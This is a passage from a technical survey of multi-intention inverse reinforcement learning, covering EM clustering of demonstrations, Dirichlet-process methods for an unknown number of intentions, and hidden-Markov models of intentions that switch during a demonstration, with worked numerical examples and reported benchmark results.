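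The 2011 paper gives these results only as plots. Vroman repeated the experiment in her doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), with twelve demonstrations of 60 steps and K set to 5. Averaged over ten runs, the expected value difference (lower is better) was 0.32 for EM with maximum likelihood IRL, 0.44 for EM with a maximum entropy method, and 1.45 for fitting one reward to all the demonstrations.

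Vroman also ran EM with five other learning methods in the M-step. Four of them lost between 1.50 and 1.78, which is worse than not clustering, and the fifth lost 1.37. This is probably because the E-step depends on the probabilities of whole demonstrations, which these methods do not fit directly. The gain from clustering therefore depended heavily on the IRL method used in the M-step. The test was also narrow, since it scored the learner only on the Student style.

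### Poor local optima

EM climbs to a nearby peak of the likelihood, which may not be the highest. Suppose Ann's and Ben's walks are unlabelled and each walk now passes two forks, with Ann going left at both and Ben going right at both. EM starts with two rewards, under which the probability of going left at a fork is 0.6 and 0.4. The first E-step gives the first reward a responsibility of 0.69 for each of Ann's walks, and the M-step raises the probability of going left under that reward to 0.69. The next three rounds raise it to 0.84, 0.96 and then above 0.99.

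If both rewards start at 50%, every responsibility is one half, so EM fits both rewards to the pooled walks and stays there. If each walk had only one fork, EM would not move from the 60% start either. No algorithm could do better on such data, because twenty anonymous single choices look the same whether they come from two walkers who have each decided where to go or from people tossing a coin.

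Random starting rewards avoid the tie, but EM can then assign long demonstrations with near certainty before it has learned good rewards. If one poor initial reward gives each action a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.45, the odds favour the first by more than 500 to 1 after 60 actions. The M-step then fits the rewards to this assignment, which reinforces it.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, found that many of these peaks have almost the same likelihood but very different rewards, so a good fit is no sign of a good answer. They proposed a better starting point:

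1. Add up each demonstration's features and group the totals with an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means.
2. Set each share ρₖ to the fraction of demonstrations in cluster k.
3. Set each θₖ either to the cluster's mean feature totals or to the result of running IRL on that cluster.
4. Continue with EM as usual.

Their guarantee covers the version that uses the means, with maximum entropy IRL. It requires most of each expert's possible demonstrations to be typical, with feature totals close together. For any three demonstrations τ, τ₁ and τ₂, where the first two are typical of one expert and the third comes from another, it also requires

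φ(τ)·φ(τ₁) − φ(τ)·φ(τ₂) ≥ d

for some positive margin d. In other words, measured along the direction of one typical demonstration, the expert's other typical demonstrations lie further out than everyone else's. A similar margin separates typical from atypical demonstrations, and limits apply to how misleading the atypical ones can be. The clustering algorithm may misplace a fraction δ of each cluster, with δ below one half.

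Under these conditions, the first round of EM changes the responsibilities by an average of at most

2δ + (1−δ) · 2(K−1) / (B+K−1)

per demonstration, on a scale where 2 means that every demonstration switches cluster completely. B grows exponentially with the margin d. With three intentions, 5% of demonstrations misplaced and B = 100, the bound is 0.14. The theorem thus places the starting point near a point where EM would stop. It does not prove that the rewards there are the true ones.

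### Matching learned rewards to true ones

Checking the rewards themselves takes some care, because the learned clusters come in no particular order and their number may be wrong. Earlier researchers matched them to the true rewards by hand or averaged the losses over a set of demonstrations. Snoswell and colleagues treated the matching as a minimum-cost flow problem. Each true reward i has a supply equal to its share of the population, each learned reward j has a demand equal to its own share, and sending one unit from i to j costs the expected value difference between them:

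GEVD = min Σ wᵢⱼ EVD(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

The amounts wᵢⱼ cannot be negative, and they must use up every supply and meet every demand. Suppose two true rewards have shares of one half each. The learner matches the first perfectly but splits the second into two rewards with shares of one quarter, one of them perfect and the other with a loss of 2. If all other pairings have higher losses, the generalised expected value difference (GEVD) is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Because the GEVD is built from expected value differences, it also does not detect errors that leave behaviour in the test environment unchanged. Snoswell and colleagues noted that a direct distance between rewards, such as EPIC, could replace expected value differences in the same matching.

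Snoswell and colleagues' benchmark, ElementWorld, is a grid whose left and right edges join up. An agent crosses from bottom to top through lanes of different elements, such as water, dirt and grass. Each intention has a penalty of 1 per step on one element and 10 on the others. They used three intentions and 100 demonstrations in each of 100 random worlds. With the new start and IRL run on each cluster, EM took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 17.2 from random rewards. Average GEVD fell from 6.75 to 3.70, close to the 3.65 of a learner that knew the labels, although the 95% intervals for the two starts just overlapped. The clustering error fell from 0.13 to 0.03, on a chance-corrected scale where 0 is perfect. The two starts gave nearly equal likelihoods on new demonstrations.

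The method also worked on taxi records from Porto, Portugal, with nearly 300,000 road segments and three clusters. Running IRL on each cluster before starting EM cut the average training time from 198 minutes to 68, with about the same likelihood on new trips. Starting from the cluster means saved no time, which Snoswell and colleagues attributed to clusters that overlapped too much for their separation condition. Between 85% and 90% of drivers appeared to share a preference for roads with higher speed limits, and the rest differed in the districts and road types they favoured. The true groups are unknown, and the experiment compared different starts for EM without testing whether three rewards predicted trips better than one.

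*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) also clusters demonstrations before inferring rewards, but it uses a learned representation of behaviour and does not require K in advance. Any method that clusters behaviour first has to allow for people who pursue the same goal in different ways.

### Sorting experts without a simulator

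Maximum likelihood IRL solves a planning problem for every reward it tries, so it needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes how Yang and colleagues used EM in 2020 to sort students into types by their learning behaviour. Their model described each student's state with 17 discrete features, and according to the 2026 paper, most multi-intention work is also limited to discrete states.

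Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, removed the planning step by considering the effect of a small change in the expert's behaviour. For example, suppose a driver cares about speed and safety, and pressing the accelerator slightly harder adds 3 units of speed but reduces safety by 1 unit. If the driver has already found the best balance, the weighted gain and loss must cancel, so 3θ₁ − θ₂ = 0, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights on speed and safety. If the weights sum to one, speed gets 0.25 and safety 0.75.

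In general, the learner first fits a smooth policy to the expert's recorded actions. It then estimates a matrix J, which holds the rate at which each feature total changes with each parameter of the policy. The recorded demonstrations are enough to estimate this, with no simulator and no new data. For an optimal expert with reward weights θ,

Jθ = 0

With limited data, the estimate Ĵ is noisy, and usually no θ solves the equation exactly. An earlier method chose the θ that made Ĵθ smallest. Ramponi and colleagues also took into account how uncertain each entry of Ĵ is, and obtained a likelihood for each expert's data D:

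log p(D|θ) = −(n/2) (Ĵθ)ᵀ S(θ)⁻¹ (Ĵθ) + constant

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and S(θ)/n is the covariance of the noise in Ĵθ. A non-zero Ĵθ counts heavily against θ when the estimate is precise and only slightly when it is noisy. This likelihood replaces the action probabilities in EM. Ramponi and colleagues also proved that, if only one θ fits the expert and the covariance is known, the error in θ has a bound that halves when the number of demonstrations quadruples.

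The method needs more labels than the 2011 algorithm because each demonstration must be labelled with the expert who produced it. The method infers only which experts share a reward. Snoswell and colleagues pointed out that it also needs more than one demonstration per expert to estimate the noise. Another weakness is that Jθ = 0 is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal policy. The result also depends on how well the fitted policy describes the expert.

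In a continuous version of the puddle world, some experts avoided the puddles by going up first, others by going down first, and one group ignored them. The gradient method grouped the experts by reward more accurately than the 2011 algorithm. The gradient method could not recover the right reward using only data from the experts who went up first, but it could when it combined their data with data from those who went down first. It took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the 2011 algorithm. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the 2011 algorithm, which had to use discretised actions and its original settings.

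Ramponi and colleagues then studied how 14 Twitter accounts chose which posts to share. They had no record of which posts each user saw, so they assumed that every post from a followed account had a 1% chance of being seen. With K set to 3, one cluster had a weight of 0.78 on the popularity of the shared posts. Its members were a bot, a company and two human-resources managers. That weight makes sense for commercial accounts, but the test is weak because it covers only 14 accounts and their true intentions are unknown.

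Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to more human data. Ten people drove on a simulated highway for a total of about five and a half hours, deciding only when to change lanes. The reward's three features were failing to move right when the right lane was free, changing lanes, and getting close to the car in front. With four clusters, the algorithm grouped three drivers who kept right and overtook slow cars, and separately grouped five who mostly wanted to keep up their speed. It gave the remaining two drivers a cluster each.

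Because the road was simulated, Likmeta and colleagues could train an artificial driver on each inferred reward and compare it with the humans. The human drivers assigned to each cluster scored better on that cluster's reward than the other humans did. The artificial driver generally scored best, but the one for the second cluster came last because its training failed.

They also tried k-means on the drivers' feature totals, the same kind of grouping that LiMIIRL starts from. It put two of the fast drivers with the three who kept right, and separated another fast driver from the rest although their inferred goals were the same. There is no true grouping to check these results against, but the example shows that people with similar goals can have quite different feature totals. Likmeta and colleagues also studied the operator of a dam on Lake Como, whose goals could change over time. They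 divided one long record into consecutive periods and fitted a reward to each.

### Demonstrations that fit several intentions

Drivers heading to three different destinations may all take the same road to the first exit. This overlap causes little trouble for the 2011 algorithm. If every intention gives the shared actions the same probability, those probabilities cancel in the E-step, and the turns after the exit determine the responsibilities. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, showed that overlap can cause more trouble in large environments with unknown dynamics, where computing the action probabilities is impractical.

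EM-GAIL works on single state-action pairs. A policy generates pairs for each intention in turn, so the label of each generated pair is known. One network learns from these pairs to predict the label, and the E-step applies it to the demonstrated pairs to get their responsibilities. In the M-step, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrated pairs from generated ones for each intention. The policy then trains on the reward −log(1−D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair was demonstrated. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also computes responsibilities for each step, but does so to track intentions that change during a demonstration.

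Bighashdel and colleagues compared EM-GAIL with InfoGAIL, a 2017 method that uses one discriminator for all intentions and adds a bonus, λ log P(i|s,a), for behaviour that reveals the intention i. On a road shared by n intentions, even the best estimate gives each one a probability of 1/n. When imitation is perfect, the bonus therefore lowers the reward for shared behaviour by λ log n, or about 1.1λ for three intentions. The policy may gain by leaving the shared road early, because doing so reveals its intention. EM-GAIL has no such term, so its reward for the shared road stays at log 2 however many intentions use it.

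That constant reward also limits what we can learn about the demonstrators from EM-GAIL. At perfect imitation, D is one half for every demonstrated pair, so all the pairs have the same reward, log 2. Such a reward is enough for imitation but gives little guidance for planning in a new environment.

To measure overlap, Bighashdel and colleagues checked how well a simple mixture of Gaussians could sort the state-action pairs, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. In a driving task with two destinations, InfoGAIL did well until this score fell to about 0.2, and then got worse. EM-GAIL was hardly affected. In a simulated robot-arm task with four target balls, EM-GAIL sorted 96.8% of the demonstrated pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for InfoGAIL and 52.6% for the mixture of Gaussians. In a hopping task with two intentions that were easy to tell apart, EM-GAIL and InfoGAIL both sorted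 about 99% correctly. In all these tests, the methods were given the number of intentions in advance.

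## When the number of intentions is unknown (from 2012)

Someone who collects anonymous driving records seldom knows how many kinds of driver they contain. If K is too small, EM has to fit one reward to people who want different things. If K is too large, it can divide one group's demonstrations among several rewards and estimate each from less data. One workaround is to set K high and merge rewards that lead to similar behaviour, as *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) does to infer a radar's objectives. The researcher then has to decide how similar the behaviour must be before two rewards are merged. From 2012, researchers tried putting a prior on the grouping, so the learner infers the number of groups together with the rewards.

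### The Dirichlet process and the Chinese restaurant process

Start with K intentions whose shares of the population are unknown and have a symmetric Dirichlet prior with parameters α/K. Suppose the learner has already assigned all but one of M demonstrations. Averaged over the unknown shares, the prior probability that the remaining one has intention k is

(nₖ + α/K) / (M − 1 + α)

where nₖ counts the other demonstrations with that intention. Now let K grow without limit. For an intention already in use, the probability tends to nₖ/(M−1+α). Any particular unused intention has a probability close to zero, but there are so many of them that together they keep α/(M−1+α), which is the probability of starting a new group. This rule is the Chinese restaurant process, named after customers who either join an occupied table, with a preference for busy ones, or sit down at an empty one.

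Suppose nine demonstrations form groups of 6 and 3, and the concentration parameter α is 1. The tenth demonstration has prior probabilities of 0.6 of joining the first group, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a new one. If it has five actions, each with probability 0.5 under both existing groups' rewards and 0.8 under a candidate reward for a new group, these probabilities become 0.31, 0.15 and 0.54.

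The Dirichlet process, written DP(α, G₀), adds a reward for each group, drawn from the prior G₀. It is a distribution over distributions. Even if G₀ is continuous, a distribution drawn from the process puts all its probability on a countable set of rewards, so two demonstrations can have exactly the same reward. Before the learner sees any actions, the probability that they do is 1/(1+α). Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared prior instead gave every task its own reward.

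The prior also implies an expected number of groups, which for M demonstrations is the sum of α/(α+i−1) for i from 1 to M. With α = 1, this is 2.9 for ten demonstrations, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand. Under this prior, new intentions keep appearing as demonstrations are added, but less and less often.

### Choi and Kim's sampler

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) combined this prior with Bayesian IRL. The reward is linear in the features, and G₀ gives each weight an independent prior, such as a normal distribution. Each demonstration comes from a single reward and has the Bayesian IRL likelihood under that reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) used a similar prior to divide demonstrations into parts with simpler rewards.

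Choi and Kim's Metropolis–Hastings sampler starts from some grouping and repeats these steps:

1. For each demonstration X, propose a group with the Chinese restaurant probabilities. If the proposal is a new group, draw its reward from G₀.
2. Accept the move with probability min(1, P(X|r*)/P(X|r)), where r is the current reward and r* the proposed one.
3. For each group, propose r* = r + (τ²/2)∇log f(r) + τε, and accept or reject it with the usual Metropolis–Hastings correction.

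In step 2, a demonstration that is a quarter as probable under the proposed reward as under its current one moves with probability 0.25. The formula omits group sizes because the proposal already accounts for them. In step 3, f(r) is the prior times the likelihood of the group's demonstrations, τ is a step size and ε is normal noise. The gradient moves the reward towards a better fit, and the noise keeps the sampler exploring. Each pass produces a guess at the grouping and at every group's reward.

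The learner can reuse these samples when a new demonstration arrives. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues averaged the known rewards, on the assumption that the newcomer had one of them. Choi and Kim also allowed for a reward nobody had shown before. Their estimate is

E[r|X] ≈ ( α P(X|r̂) r̂ + Σ nₖ P(X|rₖ) rₖ ) / Z

with the sum averaged over the samples. Z makes the weights add up to one, and r̂ is the most probable reward given the new demonstration alone. If the candidate reward in the earlier example were r̂, it would get a weight of 0.54. The formula tends to give too much weight to novelty, because r̂ stands in for the whole prior and the learner chose it to fit this very demonstration.

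### Highway drivers and Mario players

Choi and Kim's highway test had three simulated drivers. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove slowly and hit other cars. Each driver supplied three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table gives averages over ten datasets, with loss measured by expected value difference.

| Method | Loss | NMI | Groups found | Loss for a new demonstration |
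|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL on each demonstration | 0.52 | – | – | 0.41 |
| EM, K = 3 | 4.53 | 0.74 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, K = 6 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 0.35 | 0.97 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 0.36 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it was given the correct K, because it often got stuck in a poor local optimum and used only two groups. With K = 6 it ended up with 3.1 groups on average, as close to the true number as the Dirichlet process. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Choi and Kim's method finds better rewards, but weak evidence that it estimates the number of groups more accurately.

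In an 8×8 gridworld with three random rewards, the method also had a lower loss than EM with K set to 3, 6 or 9. When there were few demonstrations, neither method grouped them well, and both had about the same loss as fitting each demonstration separately.

The last test used the game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who rushed through the level. Choi and Kim had only a simulator, so they replaced Bayesian IRL with a method that does not need the dynamics. They found five groups. One of the coin collector's games was grouped with the expert's, and the enemy killer's three games were split into a group of two and a group of one. The rewards for these two groups both favoured killing enemies, but they penalised coins by different amounts, 1.00 and 0.42. EM used only three groups, even after 100 restarts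 and with K set to 4 or 8. Although there were only four players, five groups might be a fair description of how they played.

### Clustering with maximum entropy IRL

Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, kept the Chinese restaurant process but used EM and maximum entropy IRL. To reduce computation, they took one gradient step on each reward per round, whereas the 2011 algorithm solves a complete IRL problem for each intention. They also resampled each demonstration's responsibilities, which removes the small probabilities that would otherwise keep many unlikely groups in the model. On a gridworld like Choi and Kim's, with one demonstration for each of three rewards, their method took 7 rounds on average to reach the right number of groups, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. This is only a rough comparison of speed, because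 a round involves different work in the two methods.

They then simulated 25 aggressive drivers, who cut in front of other cars, and 25 evasive ones. In a gridworld, the method settled on two groups within 20 rounds. EM with K fixed at 2 often put everyone in one group. Starting with too many groups probably helped the new method avoid this.

In a more realistic driving simulator, the method split demonstrations of the same two styles into five groups of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1. Rajasekaran and colleagues matched the two largest groups to the two styles and attributed the other three to the heuristic controller that had generated the driving, which did not maximise any reward consistently. They considered it a strength that the method set those ten demonstrations aside. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn clean rewards, but the method still overestimated the number of driving styles.

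Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, objected to Choi and Kim's likelihood because the probability of a whole path depends on how many choices lie along it, as in the earlier case of three equally good routes. They combined grouping and maximum entropy IRL in a single optimisation problem, with a term that rewards low entropy in the group shares. This term is meant to keep the number of groups small, but it also favours groups of unequal size. Three groups with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, lower than the 0.69 of two equal groups. They tested the method on a simulated robot that sorted onions by either rolling them to expose blemishes or picking them up to inspect them. The method learned both behaviours with few mistakes, although one left room for improvement.

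### A neural reward with a growing number of heads

All these methods used linear rewards. The group behind EM-GAIL had earlier removed that restriction: Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a shared network and one small "head" per intention:

rₖ(s) = hₖ(b(φ(s)))

The base network b turns the state's features φ(s) into a list of reward features, and the head hₖ turns those into a reward. In the experiments, b had five hidden layers of 256 units and each head was linear, so each intention's reward was a different weighting of the same learned features. Every demonstration helped train those features.

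When the algorithm visits a demonstration, it considers the existing heads and a new, randomly initialised one. The responsibility of head k is proportional to nₖ Π πₖ(a|s), and that of the new head to α Π π_new(a|s), where the products run over the demonstration's actions. Tracking all these probabilities would soon mean tracking an unmanageable number of heads. Bighashdel and colleagues tried two ways around this:

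- Stochastic EM computes all the responsibilities, draws one head at random according to them and trains as if the demonstration belonged to it.
- Monte Carlo EM proposes a head from the Chinese restaurant process and accepts it with the same likelihood ratio as Choi and Kim's second step. It has to plan for a new head only when it proposes one.

Monte Carlo EM and stochastic EM both delete heads that have lost all their demonstrations. Monte Carlo EM took less time per round, but stochastic EM needed fewer rounds and was faster overall. Stochastic EM was also slightly more accurate.

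Two of the three benchmarks were 32×32 grids with rewards that no weighted sum of the given features could express. In one, the reward depended on whether four or five nearby cells had a certain colour. With three intentions and demonstrations of only eight steps, both versions had clearly lower losses than Choi and Kim's method and the 2011 EM algorithm, including on new random maps. Much of that gap must come from the neural reward, since the older methods could not represent the true rewards.

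A better test of adapting the number of heads compared the method with versions fixed at two or five heads, while the true number of intentions ranged from one to six. The fixed versions performed worse when their number was wrong, and the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. This supports letting the number vary, even if the inferred number is not always exact.

### Whether the count converges to the truth

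A Dirichlet process mixture can fail to find the true number of groups, however much data it gets. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves that when the data come from a single normal distribution and the model has normal groups and a fixed α, the posterior probability of one group, the correct answer, falls to zero as the data grow.

The prior explains part of this. With α = 1 and 100 demonstrations, setting one particular demonstration apart is 99 times less probable than keeping them all together. But any of the 100 could be the one set apart, so the odds between one group and one group plus a single separate demonstration are about even, and they stay about even as the dataset grows. The likelihood seldom decides between the two, because giving one typical demonstration its own reward worsens the fit by only a limited amount. In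 *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison extended the inconsistency result to many other models, including essentially all discrete ones. Demonstrations in a gridworld are discrete data, so the same problem probably arises there.

Learning α from the data can help. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that a suitable prior on α can make the inferred number of groups converge to the true number. When there are several groups, their general theorem requires that the groups do not overlap, which is a strong assumption for drivers who share a road. Choi and Kim, Rajasekaran and colleagues, and Bighashdel and colleagues kept α fixed.

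With realistic amounts of data, small extra groups may matter little. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four groups. The Dirichlet process tended to find too many groups. When they used a measure called variation of information to summarise the sampled groupings as a single representative one, they got four groups every time.

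The estimated number of groups was further off when the model of the groups was wrong. Chaumeny and colleagues repeated the test with a model that could not represent the correlation between two variables in one of the four groups. The same summary now usually gave seven groups, because the model used four to approximate that one. Replacing the Dirichlet process with an explicit prior on the number of groups made no difference. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proved that with such a prior, even a slight error in the assumed shape of the groups can drive the posterior probability of every finite number of groups to zero as data accumulate. The theorem covers families such as normal distributions and does not carry over directly to gridworld demonstrations, but IRL models can also use extra groups to compensate for their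 errors.

### Concentration, features and noise

In tests with three true intentions, Bighashdel and colleagues found that the loss was lowest with α between 0.5 and 1, and that the number of inferred intentions increased with α. But Rajasekaran and colleagues got similar results across α values from 3 to 10, even though the number of groups the prior predicts for their 50 demonstrations rises from 9 to 18 over that range. The effect of α therefore depends on how clearly the demonstrations separate into groups.

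The number of groups found can also depend on when the sampler stops. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, rebuilt Choi and Kim's approach and tested it on 20 demonstrations from two simulated experts in a 10×10 grid of coloured objects. After 300 passes, they found three groups with α at 1, 3 or 5, and four with α at 7 or 10. After 500 passes with α at 5, they found two groups, which matched the true grouping exactly.

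Adding a third expert exposed a problem with the features. One expert was supposed to seek blue objects, but the random grid contained none, so that expert only avoided red. Katupilla and Lakshminath report finding three groups, but the adjusted Rand index was only 0.58. On another grid, where all the relevant colours were present, the index was 0.48, and the sampler found three groups only briefly before merging two of them. Different rewards don't help the learner separate experts who behave in much the same way on a given map.

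Missing features can have the opposite effect. Suppose Ann takes the left path on dry days and the right path after rain, because the left one gets muddy. If the reward has no feature for mud, her walks look like those of two people with opposite tastes. Rajasekaran and colleagues noted that separate groups may be a sign of a missing feature.

Most of these methods use a noise model that fixes how reliably demonstrators pursue their reward, so they can mistake a difference in attention for a difference in intention. Suppose two walkers both prefer the left path, but one takes it at 19 of 20 forks and the other, who pays less attention, at 14 of 20. With reliability fixed, the careful walker gets larger reward weights, as consistent drivers do under the 2011 algorithm. The data are then up to 11 times as probable under two separate rewards as under a shared one. With 100 forks each at the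 same rates, the factor is over 100,000, which would easily outweigh the prior's bias toward fewer groups, and the learner would report two intentions.

Some researchers prefer to choose the number of intentions themselves. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) defends this as a way to set the level of detail. For example, a biologist may want to know whether an animal is foraging or resting, or to distinguish several kinds of foraging. Using a Dirichlet process still involves that choice, because α, the features and the noise model all affect how finely it divides behaviour.

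### The cost of sampling

Like maximum likelihood IRL, the sampler solves a planning problem for every reward it tries, which means one for each group on every pass and another whenever it tries out a new group. Choi and Kim's sampler still reached a good answer much faster than EM in their gridworld, because each EM round solved several complete IRL problems. That comparison covered only a 64-state world and two methods that both depend on repeated planning.

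Katupilla and Lakshminath's run of 500 passes over 20 demonstrations took 134 seconds with 100 states. If the planner stores the dynamics as a full table, planning time grows with the square of the number of states, so the same run with 10,000 states would take about 15 days. In a grid, where each action leads to only a handful of cells, storing only the possible moves would cut this to a few hours. Having more reward features also increases computing time, because each new group starts from a random reward, which seldom suits any demonstration when there are many features.

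Splitting the work among eight processors made Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler 4.8 times as fast, but the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the rewards, and the program then treated slightly different copies as different groups. With 16 processors, it produced 16 to 18 groups instead of two. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggested updating all the rewards in one place, which should avoid this problem.

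Bighashdel and colleagues judged that sampling would not scale to the weights of a deep network, so they sampled only the group assignments and fitted the network by gradient steps. Unlike Choi and Kim's method, theirs does not produce a distribution over rewards. It also still needs known dynamics. Mone and colleagues considered the nonparametric Bayesian methods too computationally demanding for continuous states and actions, so they inferred the number of groups from a graph of similar demonstrations instead.

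## Intentions that change during a demonstration (from 2012)

A thirsty mouse runs through a maze to a water port, drinks, explores a few dead ends and goes home. The clustering methods described so far would give this whole demonstration one label, but no reward based only on places and actions can explain it. Under such a reward, the soft-optimal policy at a junction is the same on every visit. If the mouse turns towards the water on its way in and towards home on its way out, the best-fitting reward gives each turn a probability of one half, as it did for Ann's and Ben's pooled walks. Extra clusters do not help, because every demonstration contains both turns, so the learner has to work out where the intention changes within each one.

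### Dividing a demonstration into subgoals

Michini and How's *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) labels individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. Each label stands for a subgoal, which is a single state with a positive reward, while every other state has a reward of zero. The likelihood of an action is the one from Bayesian IRL, and a Chinese restaurant process lets the number of subgoals grow. The sampler redraws the label of each step i, choosing an existing subgoal g with probability proportional to

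n_g · P(aᵢ|sᵢ,g)

where n_g counts the other steps with that subgoal. It then redraws the subgoals themselves.

Only states that the demonstrator visited can be subgoals, so Michini and How could solve one planning problem per visited state at the start and reuse the solutions in every round of sampling. In simple tests, the method did about as well as other IRL algorithms on ordinary tasks. It also handled tasks that begin and end in the same state, which the other algorithms could not do without modification.

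The formula ignores the order of the steps. Suppose 60 steps have subgoal A, 30 have subgoal B, and one more step has probability 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B. Leaving aside the small chance of a new subgoal, the odds of A to B are 60 × 0.2 to 30 × 0.7, or 12 to 21. The step therefore gets label B with probability 0.64, even if the steps just before and after it belong to A. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) developed the subgoal approach further, on the premise that even a single demonstration may be easier to explain in parts.

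### Learning the switches

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, modelled the switches directly. Their example is a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model has several linear rewards and a probability τ(r′|r,s) of switching from reward r to reward r′ in state s. EM learns both the rewards and the switching probabilities. If the probability of switching is zero everywhere, the method reduces to the 2011 clustering algorithm.

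The switching probabilities can be separate numbers for each visited state, or they can depend on features such as the driver's speed. The feature-based version can predict switches in places that no demonstration covered. In a simulated 5×5 grid, Nguyen and colleagues removed every demonstration that passed a particular barrier, and the model still closely estimated the chance of a switch there.

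They also fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. One reward favoured driving straight to the destination, and the other a detour along particular roads. A driver on the detour was likely to keep to it at low speed and to switch to the direct route at high speed. The model fitted the trips better than the 2011 algorithm, but the score covered all 59 trips, including those used for fitting. Since the 2011 algorithm is a special case of the new one, a better fit to the same trips is weak evidence that drivers switch.

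### The hidden chain of intentions

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), which Zhu and colleagues introduced in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, is a hidden Markov model with a reward behind each hidden state. At each step t, the demonstrator has one of K intentions, zₜ. The first intention is i with probability Πᵢ, and intention i gives way to intention j with probability Λᵢⱼ, whatever the demonstrator's location. Leaving out the dynamics, which again cancel, a demonstration and its intentions have the joint probability

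Π_{z₀} π_{z₀}(a₀|s₀) × Λ_{z₀z₁} π_{z₁}(a₁|s₁) × Λ_{z₁z₂} π_{z₂}(a₂|s₂) × …

The E-step needs the probability of each intention at each step. Adding up every possible sequence of intentions is hopeless, since three intentions and 500 steps allow 3⁵⁰⁰ of them. The forward-backward algorithm gets the same answer in two passes. The forward pass computes the probability of everything up to step t, with intention i at that step:

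Aₜ(i) = πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ) Σⱼ Aₜ₋₁(j) Λⱼᵢ, starting from A₀(i) = Πᵢ πᵢ(a₀|s₀)

The backward pass computes the probability of everything after step t, given intention i at that step:

Bₜ(i) = Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ πⱼ(aₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) Bₜ₊₁(j), starting from 1 at the last step

The responsibility of intention i for step t is then Aₜ(i)Bₜ(i), divided by the sum of this product over all intentions.

Suppose a mouse seeks either water or home, is equally likely to start with either intention, and keeps its intention from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Its three recorded actions have probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 under the water intention, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under the home intention. The middle action alone favours home, but given all three actions, the probability that the mouse was seeking water at that step is 0.84.

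In the M-step, Πᵢ becomes the average responsibility of intention i for the first step. Λᵢⱼ becomes the expected number of changes from i to j, divided by the expected number of steps from which i could have changed. Each reward then has its own problem, which is to maximise

Σₜ P(zₜ=i|demonstration) log πᵢ(aₜ|sₜ)

summed over all demonstrations.

For this last part, Zhu and colleagues used a method that Kalweit and colleagues had published in 2020. The policy is a softmax of Q-values, but the value of the next state uses an ordinary maximum instead of a smooth one:

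Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

The algorithm puts each recorded step into intention i's dataset with probability equal to its responsibility, then counts how often each action occurs in each state. Call these frequencies π̂(a|s). In a softmax policy, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logs of the two probabilities. Now define

μ(s,a) = log π̂(a|s) − γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

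Therefore, r(s,a) − μ(s,a) must be the same for every action available in s. With m actions, this gives m linear equations per state, which the algorithm solves by least squares. Because μ depends on Q, the algorithm then updates Q and repeats until the values settle. For example, if two actions have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 and lead to equally good states, their rewards are 0.69 and −0.69.

The equations determine the differences between the rewards in a state, but not their overall level. The smallest solution makes the rewards average zero in every state, which is a convention for choosing among the rewards that the shaping ambiguity allows.

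The method also assumes that the demonstrator plans as if its current intention will last forever, so a mouse heading home would give no weight to the drink it may want later.

### Rewards that drift

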